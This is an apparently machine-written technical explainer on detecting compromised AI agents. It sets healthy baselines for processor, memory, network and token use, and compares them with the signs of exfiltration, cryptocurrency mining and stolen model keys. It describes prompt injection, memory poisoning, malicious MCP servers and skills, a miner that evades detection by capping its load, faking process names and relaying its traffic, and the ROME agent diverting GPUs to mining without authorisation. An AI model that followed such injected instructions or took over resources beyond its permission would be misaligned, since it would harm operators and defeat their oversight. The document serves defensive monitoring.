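# Detecting Compromised AI Agents from Outbound Traffic and Resource Use

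## What does a compromised agent do that can be measured from outside?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes a request to run a command, fetch a page or query a service. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. An agent usually acts with the permissions of the person who started it, and often nobody approves each step, so an agent that goes wrong can do a lot of harm before anyone checks. It may copy private files to a stranger's server, or run a cryptocurrency miner on its operator's machines.

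A compromised agent is one whose actions or host machine serve someone other than its operator. Defenders can sometimes detect one without reading its output, by using records that the agent does not keep: the network's connection log, the operating system's measurements of processor time and memory use, and the model provider's bill.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, counts any software as an agent if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. This definition can include a script of a few dozen lines as well as branded products.

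### One session, step by step

Suppose an operator asks an agent to repair a failing test in a code repository. The run from this request to the final answer is called a session. The agent's framework (the program around the model, such as Claude Code) first sends the task to the model, usually over the internet to a provider's servers. To do this, the agent's machine looks up the provider's address in the DNS, the internet's directory of names, and opens an encrypted connection, which also carries the reply. A network log records this exchange as a flow, with the two addresses, a start time, a duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction. The provider counts the tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and bills for them.

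Very little happens on the machine itself during this step. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 programming tasks and found that the framework used a steady 185 MB or so of memory, with low and stable readings while the model was reasoning.

An agent makes a tool call when the model's reply contains a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The framework parses the request and starts a new process inside the sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, records which process started which, and its cgroups mechanism tracks the processor time and memory that a group of processes uses. These readings rise by different amounts depending on the command. In measurements by Zheng and colleagues, operations in the version-control program Git added 13.5 MB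 of memory on average, while spikes from test runs reached 518 MB at the 95th percentile with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model.

An agent can run tests without using the network. Fetching a web page adds a DNS lookup and a download from a new address, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed in *ANT* when they recorded Claude Code at work. Claude Code passes web searches to the model's provider, so most of the search traffic goes to the same place as the reasoning traffic, and the sites behind the results may not appear in the log. The 3,114 sessions that Li and colleagues collected averaged about 89 flows and 33 MB each.

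The framework then adds the tool's output to the conversation and sends it to the model, which starts the next turn and produces another burst of traffic to the provider. An ordinary agent therefore repeatedly uploads pieces of its operator's files to an outside company, with permission. Any attempt to detect theft by looking for data leaving the machine has to account for these authorized uploads.

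Real agents are a little more complex than this single chain. Many reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which small helper programs, called servers, offer functions to the agent. Canale and Soulis describe the result as a process tree made up of the agent's main program, the MCP servers it has started, and the shells and browsers they drive. This tree is visible from the kernel but not from a network sensor, which records a connection but not the process that opened it. Some agents also use a model on the same machine, and calls to that model load the processor or graphics card instead of adding to outside traffic and a provider's bill.

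Encryption hides the text of an agent's traffic but not the volume and timing of its packets. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that the order of an agent's steps and the delays of its tools leave recognisable signatures in those packets. The paper treats this as a threat to users because an eavesdropper can collect the signatures, but a defender can collect them too.

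### How an agent comes to serve someone else

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker who can place a sentence on a web page, in an email or in a code comment can therefore give the agent instructions, a method called indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a delayed form of attack, in which a document retrieved during a routine search corrupts the agent's long-term memory and the agent misbehaves weeks later in an unrelated session. In MINJA, one of the attacks in the survey, attackers who could only send queries planted false memories with a success rate of 98.2%. Chu adds that such an attack may show no detectable anomaly either when it enters or when it takes effect. That claim seems too strong for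 network monitoring, because if the planted memory leads the agent to upload a file, the upload still creates a network flow, although the delay means it can no longer be traced to its cause.

Attackers can also supply the tools an agent uses. The model learns what an MCP server offers by reading its description, where a malicious server can hide instructions. Chu notes that such a server looks to the agent like any legitimate provider. Skills, which are bundles of written instructions that extend an agent, carry the same risk. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found malicious skills on the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. A malicious software package doesn't need to influence the model, because its installation script runs as code, which the model may never read.

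An attacker who can reach the containers, graphics processors, management interfaces or model account keys doesn't need to deceive the model. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry on stolen computing power in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that exposed interfaces make it easy to deploy containers that mine cryptocurrency and to multiply them. It also lists the ShadowRay campaign, in which attackers mined on the graphics processors of machines they had broken into. A thief who has only the model key can run up the bill from outside the operator's systems, a practice called LLMjacking. The operator's sandbox then shows nothing unusual, and the only sign is a rising token count.

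Even without an attacker, an agent with a goal and broad permissions can take steps that nobody authorised. ROME, a research agent, diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining during its training, according to its developers. Each step may even be allowed on its own. For example, an agent with permission to read a customer database and post to a public code repository could leak the database by doing one after the other. Chu makes the general point that agents can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, and the survey's classification allows for cases with no malicious payload.

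Incidents with different causes can look identical from outside. If a sandbox connects to an unfamiliar server and sends it 200 MB, the cause may be a poisoned web page, a bad skill, an intruder in the container, or a plan that the model made by itself. The flow record would have the same values in each case, so somebody has to go through the agent's logs to find the cause.

### Exfiltration and resource theft

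Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. ATT&CK, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and many security teams use as a common vocabulary, sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's purpose) and technique (the means). It lists exfiltration as a tactic (TA0010), with techniques that include sending data over the channel through which the attacker already controls the machine and uploading files to code repositories, cloud storage and text-sharing sites. Coding agents also use some of these services for legitimate work.

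Resource theft is the use of an operator's processors, bandwidth or paid model calls for purposes the operator did not choose. The nearest ATT&CK entry is MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019), technique T1496 under the tactic Impact. Its examples include mining cryptocurrency, selling the victim's bandwidth to proxy networks, generating text messages for profit and sending spam through cloud messaging services. Mining falls under a narrower entry, Compute Hijacking (T1496.001). For both entries, MITRE notes that preventive controls do not easily stop the technique because it abuses features the system is supposed to have. For example, a sandbox that can compile a large program can also be used to mine cryptocurrency.

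MITRE last revised the general Resource Hijacking text in October 2025. The current edition of the catalogue, v20, came out on 13 October 2026 and, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), adds techniques that focus on AI or that AI enables. The definitions of exfiltration and resource hijacking both assume an adversary, but an agent like ROME has none. For detection, it makes more sense to go by the effect, which is that data has left without permission or computing power has gone to a job the operator did not set.

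OWASP, a foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, issued its current Top 10 for applications built on language models on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). "Unbounded consumption" is sixth in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, up from tenth a year earlier. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the risk as an application that lets users run a model to an excessive and uncontrolled degree, which can lead to outages, financial loss or the copying of the model. This is a weakness in a product, whereas ATT&CK's Resource Hijacking is something an attacker does. The two overlap when a thief exploits a missing limit, but an agent that repeats a failing step all night with no cap on its spending arguably falls only under OWASP's category.

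### Why measure from outside, and what the counters leave out

An agent's answers about a session, or the summary it writes at the end, can miss a compromise because the model works only from the text in front of it. If an installation script starts a background process and prints only "done", nothing else about the process enters the conversation, and even an honest summary will omit it. Someone else can also control the text. Unit 42 found a skill that made the agent fetch a list of affiliate links from an outside domain before it answered any financial question, and the user received what looked like expert advice. The connection to that domain appeared in the traffic every time, so Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's outside connections with its documentation.

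The kernel and the network keep their counters independently of the model. If a process uses four seconds of processor time, the kernel records four seconds, whatever the agent later writes about it. However, an attacker who takes over the kernel can falsify what it reports. This is a practical concern with cryptocurrency miners, because the malware that MITRE lists under Compute Hijacking includes Skidmap, a rootkit (software that conceals an intruder's presence) that runs in the kernel. Readings taken off the machine, at a network gateway or from the provider's bill, remain reliable after that kind of takeover.

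The harder problem is that counters measure activity, not purpose. Canale and Soulis point out that any agent could have a "behavioural twin", a program with the same processes and connections that talks to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that looks only at processes and connections cannot tell the two apart. They tested two such rules on 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and the rules flagged every twin. The tests ran on a single workstation, so the error rates would not mean much elsewhere, but the argument does not depend on them. Canale and Soulis were trying to find agents, but the argument also applies to judging whether an agent is compromised. An agent that sends a backup to its company's storage account has a twin that sends the same backup to a thief's account with the same storage company. To tell them apart, a defender must know who owns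 the account and whether the task called for a backup.

Heavy resource use is no better as a sign of compromise. When Zheng and colleagues ran 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent launched the same test command at least three times in a row in 108 of them, and in one case 56 times. At worst, these loops left 502 MB of memory unreleased. The agent was trying to fix a bug, but on a graph its memory use could look like a runaway process or a compromise.

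In Li and colleagues' collection, the number of traffic flows also does not clearly separate misuse from harmless use. Dividing their totals gives an average of about 132 flows per session of cybersecurity misuse, which falls between the averages for harmless question-answering sessions (88) and harmless sessions in which the agent operated applications (219). Trained classifiers used more information, including the size, direction and timing of packets, but seven of the 13 methods tested still flagged fewer than half of the malicious sessions. The test set held only 20 malicious sessions. The methods had the most trouble when a malicious job followed the same course as an ordinary one.

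## What do the traffic and resource use of a healthy agent look like?

Security teams call the measured range of normal behaviour a baseline and treat readings outside it as unusual. A baseline is hard to set for an agent because a healthy agent is close to idle for most of a session, and then one command can take gigabytes of memory for a second or two. Several groups published measurements in 2026 that show this general pattern, although their figures differ a lot with the kind of work and how each group set up its sandboxes.

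### Processor and memory use

Zheng and colleagues recorded single sessions in the most detail. They ran Claude Code on 111 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real problems in public code repositories. It attempted all 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on a local graphics processor, and 33 of them again with Claude Haiku 4.5, which it reached over the internet, for a total of 144 runs. Each run had its own container, with no resource limits, on a 24-core machine with 128 GB of memory. The researchers sampled processor and memory use once a second. The median run took about eight minutes.

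Average processor use was 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. In the Haiku runs, 8.2% of the one-second samples would trigger an alarm set at 50% of one core, or nearly 30 samples in a run of average length, and the highest peaks passed 175%. With GLM, only 0.5% of samples were above 50%, so a limit that suits one model would not suit the other, even though the agent software is the same. An alarm on the average over several minutes would ignore the short peaks but react several minutes late.

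Memory use has a steadier baseline of about 185 MB, which is what Claude Code's own program occupies. Test runs and package installations regularly raised the container's use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the heaviest tasks peaked at 2 to 4 GB, so a healthy agent would regularly exceed a threshold set slightly above the baseline.

The floor also comes from one set-up, in which the agent's framework ran inside the container. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes lightweight sandboxes that used about 50 MB when idle and about 200 MB at their peak. An alert set at 250 MB would never fire on those sandboxes but would fire on nearly every test run in Zheng and colleagues' containers. Usage can also exceed 4 GB. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten agent applications and found a median sandbox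 peak of about 0.8 GB, but one session reached 28 GB while it compiled code and ran unit tests.

Most bursts also lasted only one or two seconds, and memory could change by up to 2.9 GB between consecutive samples. In the most extreme of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, a repair to a medical-imaging library, the container averaged 264 MB, peaked at 4,060 MB (15.4 times as much), and returned to about 230 MB within seconds. A limit near the average would raise an alarm whenever the agent ran a demanding test, but one above the peak would leave almost 3.8 GB in which an unwanted process could run unnoticed for the rest of the session.

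Slower sampling hides a healthy agent's short memory bursts, but it would also hide short bursts from something malicious. If a container uses 4,060 MB for two seconds of a minute and 230 MB for the rest, its average for that minute is about 360 MB, so the burst barely shows.

Knowing when the agent was making a tool call helps in interpreting memory bursts. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the sampled time and contained 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB, so a burst outside a tool call would be a fairly good reason to look closer. With GLM, tool calls contained only 67.3% of the bursts, so about a third came at other times in healthy runs.

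Setting a separate threshold for each task is difficult because an operator would struggle to predict a task's peak memory, which ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks, a factor of 20. The number of conversation rounds predicted a run's duration moderately to well but barely predicted its peak memory. Knowing which tool the agent called is not enough to predict peak memory either, because it varied 13.7-fold among calls to Bash, the command shell, depending on the command.

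Even runs of the same task can differ. Zheng and colleagues ran one repair task three times, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The agent changed different files and wrote a different solution each time. Earlier runs are therefore a weak guide to the next one, although three runs of a single task are too few to show how much runs usually vary. The whole study also covers only one agent framework and one benchmark, so its figures describe Claude Code repairing software, not agents in general.

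### Comparison with older cloud workloads

Much existing monitoring was developed for other kinds of software. Serverless functions are short pieces of code that a cloud provider runs on request, microservices are small, continuously running programs that together make up an application, and batch jobs are long computations that no user is waiting for. Zheng and colleagues compared their coding agent with typical figures for all three.

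| | Serverless functions | Microservices | Batch jobs | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run time | 100 ms to 2 s | Long-running | Minutes to hours | 5 to 11 minutes |
| Memory | 128–512 MB | Steady, about 1 GB | Grows with the data | 185 MB idle, peaks of 2–4 GB |
| Peak memory relative to average | About 1.5× | 2–3× | About 1× | 15.4× |
| Processor use | Brief spike | 10–40% | 80–100% | 7.6–13.2% of one core on average, peaks above 175% |
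| Repeatability | Deterministic | Mostly deterministic | Deterministic | 1.8-fold difference in run time |
| Pattern | Flat | Steady, with a daily cycle | Stable rise | Bursts separated by quiet |

The memory ratio exaggerates the contrast because the agent's 15.4 is its worst case, while the other columns give typical values. The task that peaked at 197 MB barely rose above the floor. The processor row is more useful to a defender, since hours of heavy load are expected on a batch machine but would be odd in an agent that normally uses a tenth of one core.

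### Network traffic

The largest published collection of agent traffic is the ANT dataset of Li and colleagues. They ran five combinations of agent and model on two Alibaba Cloud servers, one domestic and one overseas. Three used Claude Code with different models, and the other two used OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each session ran in its own virtual network so that its packets could not mix with another session's, and tcpdump captured all packets in both directions. The agent's log supplied a timestamp for each model call and tool call.

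The result was 3,114 sessions on 20 kinds of task, with 276,417 flows and 104.07 GB of traffic. A session averages about 33 MB and 89 flows overall, or about 27 MB and 82 flows without the 416 sessions of deliberate cybersecurity misuse. The kind of work makes a much bigger difference, based on averages calculated from Li and colleagues' totals.

| Kind of work | Sessions | Traffic per session | Flows per session | Traffic per flow |
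|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and repairing software | 516 | 65 MB | 40 | 1.6 MB |
| Operating applications | 315 | 47 MB | 219 | 0.21 MB |
| General question answering | 1,014 | 16 MB | 88 | 0.19 MB |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 10 MB | 50 | 0.20 MB |

Software sessions moved the most data over the fewest connections, probably because the agent downloads whole repositories and packages, while an agent answering questions opens many pages and takes a little from each. An alarm on data volume would therefore flag healthy coding agents, and an alarm on the number of connections would flag healthy agents that operate applications.

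In both question answering and evidence assessment, a little under 60% of the traffic went to or from the model's provider, including Claude Code's web searches. Most of the rest came from the agent's own activity, such as fetching pages. A healthy session thus exchanges most of its traffic with one familiar destination and the rest with a changing set of others.

Data from live use partly show how much that set changes. Chang and colleagues examined a day of traffic from a deployed assistant similar to OpenClaw, which made 4,389 web fetches. About a quarter of the distinct addresses were fetched more than once, and fetches of these addresses made up 64% of the total. The other 36% went to addresses visited only once that day, so a rule that flags every new page would flag more than a third of ordinary fetches. A network sensor usually sees only the site, not the page's full address, and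 sites probably repeat more often than pages.

The ANT totals are seriously limited as a baseline for detecting exfiltration because they combine inbound and outbound traffic. A software session's 65 MB may be nearly all downloads, which would make a 20 MB upload extraordinary, or it may include large uploads to the model. Li and colleagues have released the packet captures, so a defender could separate the two directions. The totals also yield only averages, and a defender setting an alarm threshold needs to know how much ordinary sessions vary.

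Many agents send the model the entire conversation so far at every step, so their uploads to the provider tend to grow during a long session until the framework shortens the conversation. Chang and colleagues give examples of how large these legitimate uploads can be. In one production session, the 261st step had an input of 166,721 tokens and an output of 151. At roughly four characters per token, that input is about 670 KB of text. For an agent that operated a desktop, repeated transfers of instructions, tool results and earlier observations totaled more than 10 MB per session.

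ANT's sessions also came from a controlled testbed with public benchmark tasks and no real users. Harmless tasks that would have changed something, such as booking a train, ran against simulated services on the local machine. Some of the 219 flows in an average application session may therefore have gone to these local services, while a real agent would reach such services over the internet. Li and colleagues warn that packet timing may differ in real deployments.

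Some healthy agents have no outside traffic from their sandboxes. Amazon's Sandman service supplies sandboxes in which models practise programming during training, and its default set-up for software tasks blocks all outgoing connections except replies. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents' own programs as running outside the sandbox, so calls to the model do not need to leave it. A single attempted connection stands out against a baseline of zero, but it need not be malicious. In the paper's tests, 11 of 500 known-good repairs received a different verdict when outgoing traffic was blocked, which suggests that some ordinary test suites rely on network access.

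### Longer sessions and live deployments

Benchmark tasks end quickly because nobody interrupts them. *CacheWise* (2026) analysed sessions of people in a research lab who used Claude Code on open-source projects. The median time from first to last model request was 36 minutes, and the longest sessions ran for more than 2.6 hours.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions, gathered from 43 developers over about eight months, and shows how uneven real use is. The median session made 25 tool calls, but one session in a hundred made more than 1,438. Single calls lasted from milliseconds to hours. Only 4% took longer than a minute, but those calls made up 85% of the total time that tools spent running. An alarm on any command that lasts over a minute would therefore flag few calls but most of the legitimate tool time.

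Real sessions also contain long idle periods. Chang and colleagues studied 35,037 sessions of a deployed coding agent over 24 hours and found that the median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted one to ten minutes, while the agent waited for a person or another agent, and some lasted overnight. The sandbox stayed in place throughout. Sudden activity after eight idle hours may just mean that the user has returned, which the time of their last message would confirm.

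Agents in production also show long quiet periods and sudden bursts. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports processor and memory readings taken once a minute for eight hours from about 100 sandboxes at the Chinese company Ant Group. The readings were spiky even at that slow rate. They were published on a relative scale to protect the company's data, so they confirm the pattern but can't be used to set an alarm threshold in megabytes. In separate laboratory runs sampled every second, the processor was idle more than 80% of the time and memory more than 50%.

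Amazon's training sandboxes are also mostly idle. In a sample of 198, Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of their reserved processor capacity and 1.9% of their reserved memory. For a sandbox with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, the usual size in their experiments, that would be about a fifth of one processor and 160 MB. In traces from two groups of training runs, the sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model.

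When two training runs started together on the same service, requests for new sandboxes reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second. No single session would reveal this burst. An intruder who starts many mining containers could cause a similar one, and a defender would need the training schedule to tell them apart.

### Tokens

Token use is even more skewed than memory use. At the list prices Zhu and colleagues applied, the median session cost $0.61, the average was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost more than $178. An alarm set at ten times the median would go off at $6.10, well below the average.

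Healthy agents also use far more input tokens than output tokens. The ratio across the whole collection was almost 300 to 1, because the model processes the accumulated conversation again at each step. Providers temporarily store that conversation in a prefix cache and charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for the part they can reuse. Token counts can therefore rise steeply while the bill rises slowly, so the two need separate baselines.

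It is normal for a healthy agent's spending to jump after a pause, because its cached conversation may have expired. In the coding deployment that Chang and colleagues studied, the cache expired after five minutes, and this happened at least once in 59.4% of sessions. The next request then had to process the whole history at a higher price. They estimated that these expiries caused 31.5% of the total cost.

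Another legitimate jump in token use comes when a conversation grows too long and the framework asks the model to summarise it. These summaries used an average of 176,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. The median model call in Zhu and colleagues' collection produced 214 output tokens, so one routine summary can produce as much output as more than 20 typical calls.

### Agents that use graphics processors

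There is less evidence on graphics processors. Chang and colleagues tested a research agent that designs and runs machine-learning experiments, and some of its tasks lasted several hours. The experiments took 90% of the running time, and the model's reasoning took a small part of the rest. Charges for the sandbox, which included a graphics processor, made up over 99% of the estimated cost. A healthy agent of this kind can occupy expensive hardware for hours while making few model calls, so whoever monitors it needs to know which experiment the operator asked for before treating a long run or a high hardware bill as suspicious.

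An agent whose model runs locally should look different, with the GPU busy during reasoning and less busy while an ordinary command runs. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM locally but sampled only CPU and memory use, so their data cannot provide a GPU baseline.

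## How do cryptocurrency mining and stolen model use show up in resource readings?

A healthy agent works in short bursts with long pauses between them, whereas a cryptocurrency miner is meant to keep the processor busy all the time, because each calculation it completes has a small chance of earning money. Stolen model use appears instead as extra tokens or a busier model server.

### How mining works

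Monero, the currency in most of the cases below, records its transactions in a public chain of blocks. Miners compete to add the next block and collect the reward. They use a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. A miner wins if the hash of its block falls below a target that the network sets, so it keeps changing the block slightly and hashing it again until one does.

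A single machine might wait years to win a block, so most miners join a pool, which shares out the work and the earnings. The miner connects to the pool and receives a job containing the block's data and a target much easier to reach than the network's. It puts a trial number, called a nonce, into the data, computes the hash and compares the result with the target. It repeats this with a new nonce hundreds or thousands of times a second. The miner sends any result that meets the pool's target back as a share, which is evidence of work done, and the pool pays in proportion to shares. When any miner on the network adds a block, work on the old one becomes worthless and the pool sends a new job. Monero's *Technical specs* gives the time between blocks as two minutes.

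The mining loop doesn't wait for a person or a model's reply, so the processor load should stay level for hours, whatever the agent is doing. The miner needs to exchange only short messages with the pool, but must do so for as long as it runs, so its network connection lasts a long time and carries very little data.

### The connection to the pool

Miners and pools exchange these messages using a protocol called Stratum. reaster.dev's *How pools dispatch work and miners send shares back* lists four requests in Monero's version: "login" identifies the miner, "getjob" requests work, "submit" returns a share, and "keepalived" stops the connection from timing out. The pool can also send a new job without a request. Each message is a line of text, sent unencrypted or encrypted with TLS, which also protects ordinary websites.

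In the example login in *Stratum mining protocol*, the miner sends the wallet address to be paid and the name and version of its software, the open-source miner XMRig. The pool replies with 76 bytes of block data, a job identifier and a target that about one in 10,000 hashes will meet. In benchmarks published with RandomX, Monero's hash function, one laptop processor computed 1,700 hashes a second. At that rate, it would send a share, a hash that meets the target, about every six seconds. If each exchange took 500 bytes, the miner would generate about 7 MB of traffic a day. An average software session in Li and colleagues' collection moved 65 MB, so an alarm on traffic volume would miss the miner.

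An alarm on connection duration is more likely to work, because few of an agent's downloads last for hours. But a long connection isn't proof of compromise, since an assistant that waits for chat messages may also keep a nearly idle connection open all day.

If the traffic is unencrypted, a network sensor can search for the word "login" next to a wallet address, or for the name of the mining program. TLS hides that text but leaves the mining pool's address visible, so a defender can still compare the address with a list of known pools. This comparison fails if a relay passes messages between the miner and the pool, because the sensor then records only the relay's address.

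The timing of new jobs is harder to hide. Monero's blocks are public, and a miner that receives its new job late wastes work on an old block. In principle, a defender could compare when small incoming messages arrive with when new blocks appear, even if the messages are encrypted and relayed. A single match could be coincidence, but matches on block after block for several hours would be hard to explain by anything other than mining.

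A network sensor may also detect the miner earlier, while it is being transferred to the machine. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes an AI gateway (a server that passes requests on to models) that downloaded the miner XMRig before its first observed connection to a mining pool.

### Memory use

Monero adopted the RandomX mining algorithm in November 2019 so that ordinary processors could compete with specialised mining chips. RandomX does this partly by requiring a lot of memory. It computes each hash by running small random programs on a simulated processor, and those programs keep reading from a large table called the Dataset.

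The RandomX specification gives the Dataset's size as the sum of two numbers:

$$2{,}147{,}483{,}648 + 33{,}554{,}368 = 2{,}181{,}038{,}016 \text{ bytes}$$

The Dataset takes up just under 2,080 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), or about 2.2 GB. All the miner's threads share it, and each thread also needs 2 MiB of working space, called a scratchpad. A miner with $n$ threads therefore needs about $2{,}080 + 2n$ MiB, plus a little for the program itself, so adding threads barely changes the total.

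The miner can't release this memory between hashes. Each hash runs eight programs of 2,048 rounds each, and every round reads 64 bytes from an unpredictable place in the Dataset, for a total of 16,384 reads, or 1 MiB of data. At 1,700 hashes a second, the laptop processor would make about 28 million reads a second. The Dataset's contents depend on a key that Monero changes every 2,048 blocks, or about every 2.8 days, so the same Dataset can stay in memory that long.

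The coding agent in Zheng and colleagues' tests, by contrast, used about 185 MB at rest and reached peaks of 2 to 4 GB only briefly. Those peaks are as high as a miner's steady use or higher, so an alarm set above 4 GB to tolerate healthy test runs would never go off for a miner that holds 2.2 GB. The lowest reading separates the two much better, because with a miner running beside the agent, the sandbox's memory would not fall below about 2.4 GB, even between tool calls.

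Some healthy programs also raise the floor. A database the agent started for its tests may keep its memory until the session ends, and repeated test runs can fail to release memory. A raised floor is therefore a reason to find out which process holds the memory.

A miner can also use less memory by running RandomX in light mode, which needs only 256 MiB because it recalculates parts of the Dataset as needed. In the published benchmarks for four desktop and laptop processors, light mode ran at 15% to 29% of the normal speed. An intruder who chose light mode would lose most of the income, but the miner would use less memory than many healthy processes do.

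Linux's memory accounting can also hide a miner's memory use. RandomX runs faster with large memory pages, which a sufficiently privileged program can reserve in advance. By default, the kernel leaves these reserved pages out of the main cgroup memory counter and tracks them in a separate one. A defender who reads only the main counter could see a busy processor and almost no memory use.

RandomX 2.0 probably changes resource readings little. coinpro.ch's *Monero Under Pressure* dates its release to 25 March 2026. In *RandomX v2 testing*, the developer SChernykh lists longer programs and several changes to the calculations, but no change to the size of the Dataset or scratchpad.

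### Processor use

If an intruder runs a miner in a sandbox with four processor cores and limits it to half of them, the miner uses two cores continuously. That is about 15 times the average use of Zheng and colleagues' coding agent, which was 13.2% of one core with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the other model they tested, the miner would use about 26 times as much as the agent.

| Reading over eight minutes | Healthy coding agent | Miner on two cores |
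|---|---|---|
| Average processor use | 13.2% of one core | 200% of one core |
| One-second samples above 50% of one core | 8.2% | 100% |
| Total processor time | 63 core-seconds | 960 core-seconds |
| Lowest memory use | About 185 MB | About 2.2 GB |
| Highest memory use | 2–4 GB in the heaviest tasks | About 2.2 GB |

A fixed threshold on CPU use could still get this case wrong. A test run that uses all four cores reaches 400%, twice the miner's level, so an alarm set at 250% would flag the test and miss the miner. But a 30-second test run uses 120 core-seconds in total, and the miner uses that much every minute it runs. An alarm that adds up CPU use above the normal level over time would therefore catch the miner.

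Alerts based on duration can also be false alarms, because a large build can keep several cores busy for an hour and long commands account for most of the time that healthy agents' tools spend running. It helps to check whether the agent is supposed to be running anything. The median session in Chang and colleagues' coding deployment was active 20% of the time. At that rate, a ten-hour session would have eight idle hours, during which the miner would use 16 core-hours. A miner that an installation script left in the background also keeps running after the tool call has ended, whereas a build that the agent started should finish or time out.

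This check fails if the agent itself starts the miner as an ordinary tool call and waits for it, because the processor load then falls inside a tool call, where load is expected. The remaining suspicious sign is a command that doesn't finish, and a defender would have to look at what the command was.

An intruder can lower the cap further, but this slows the miner. A miner limited to a tenth of one core would use less processor time than the agent does, and would compute about 40 hashes a second on the laptop in the benchmarks. It would still need the whole 2,080 MiB Dataset. Switching to light mode to hide its memory use as well would cut its speed to about 9 hashes a second, roughly half a percent of what the laptop could do. A single miner that slow is nearly worthless, but thousands together might be worth running. An operator with many sandboxes should therefore add up their idle-time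 processor use, because a small excess in each can add up to a lot across the fleet.

The RandomX project claims that its design makes mining malware "much easier to detect" and points to a proof-of-concept detector for Windows. The project doesn't report how many miners the tool misses or how many harmless programs it flags. The claim is plausible for a miner running at full speed, which needs 2 GB of memory and constant processor time. It's much less convincing for a slow miner in light mode, and a defender would still need error rates from machines that run real builds and tests.

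### Graphics processors

RandomX is designed to run poorly on graphics processors (GPUs), so an intruder who gains access to GPUs will usually mine a currency that uses a different algorithm. Several algorithms that suit GPUs fill gigabytes of the GPU's memory with a table and read from it at random, much as RandomX does with a computer's main memory.

A GPU's driver typically reports utilisation, power and memory. On NVIDIA cards, utilisation is the share of recent time in which the card was running at least one program, so it can read 100% even when most of the chip is idle. Power, in watts, better indicates how hard the chip is working. The memory reading shows how much space programs have reserved, whether or not they are using it. A miner should show utilisation near 100%, almost constant power and a fixed amount of memory. An intruder can lower the card's power limit, but the power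 reading would still be steady, at a lower wattage.

Training a model can produce nearly constant readings for hours, though they usually vary more than a miner's because the card sometimes waits for new data or for the program to save its progress. A steady power reading is therefore only weak evidence of mining on a machine that trains models. If a miner shares a card with a training job, the job's speed may be a better guide. The two compete for the same chip, so the job should complete fewer training steps per minute than before. ROME's mining was one of these difficult cases because it ran on processors meant for its training.

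Readings from a GPU that serves a language model are easier to interpret. The model's weights occupy the card's memory once the server starts, and many servers reserve most of the remaining space for conversations, so memory use is high and steady with or without an intruder. Utilisation and power draw, however, should rise when requests arrive and fall when they stop. If both stay high while the server's request log is empty, something else is running on the card.

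### A miner designed to avoid alarms

Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, analysed malware that reached its decoy model server. The attackers targeted Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally. In their requests, they instructed the model to download and run an installer script. The script fetched a custom remote-control tool that also installs XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner.

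The malware capped the processor use of its miner, XMRig, at 50%. It gave its processes names based on "kworker", the name Linux uses for its kernel's own worker threads, and ran them from a RAM disk, a part of memory that behaves like a disk. XMRig connected only to a helper program on the same machine, which sent the mining traffic through a peer-to-peer network, so there was no single pool address to block. Every 15 minutes, a scheduled job checked whether the miner was running and restarted the malware if it wasn't.

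Each of these measures weakens a particular alarm, but all of them leave something to measure.

| What the malware does | Alarm it weakens | What a defender can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| Caps processor use | A high threshold on total load | Load that continues while the agent is idle |
| Imitates a kernel thread's name | A search for known miner names | Memory that belongs to the process, which real kernel threads don't have |
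| Runs from a RAM disk | A scan of files on disk | The kernel's record of which program started and from where |
| Sends traffic through peers | A list of known pool addresses | Outside connections that persist when there is no task |
| Restarts itself | An alarm that someone closes after stopping the miner | A new start at a regular interval |

The false name would be an especially poor disguise in an agent's sandbox. A container normally has its own process list, which doesn't include the kernel's threads, so a process named "kworker" inside the container is suspicious even if it does very little.

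Splitting the work between two processes could mislead a sensor that examines one process at a time, because the process with the heavy load connects only to its own machine, while the one with outside connections uses little processor time. A defender who combines the readings for the whole sandbox will see the constant load and the persistent outside traffic together.

Whether the cap hides mining also depends on the machine. An Ollama server without a GPU runs its model on the main processor, so 50% use may look like a model answering questions unless someone notices that it has received none. In a coding agent's sandbox, 50% would be far above the usual average. Akamai recommends monitoring for unexpected outbound connections that use QUIC or WebSocket, two protocols that the malware's peer-to-peer traffic can use. Ordinary websites and chat services use them too, so this works best where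 a defender already knows which connections the agent needs.

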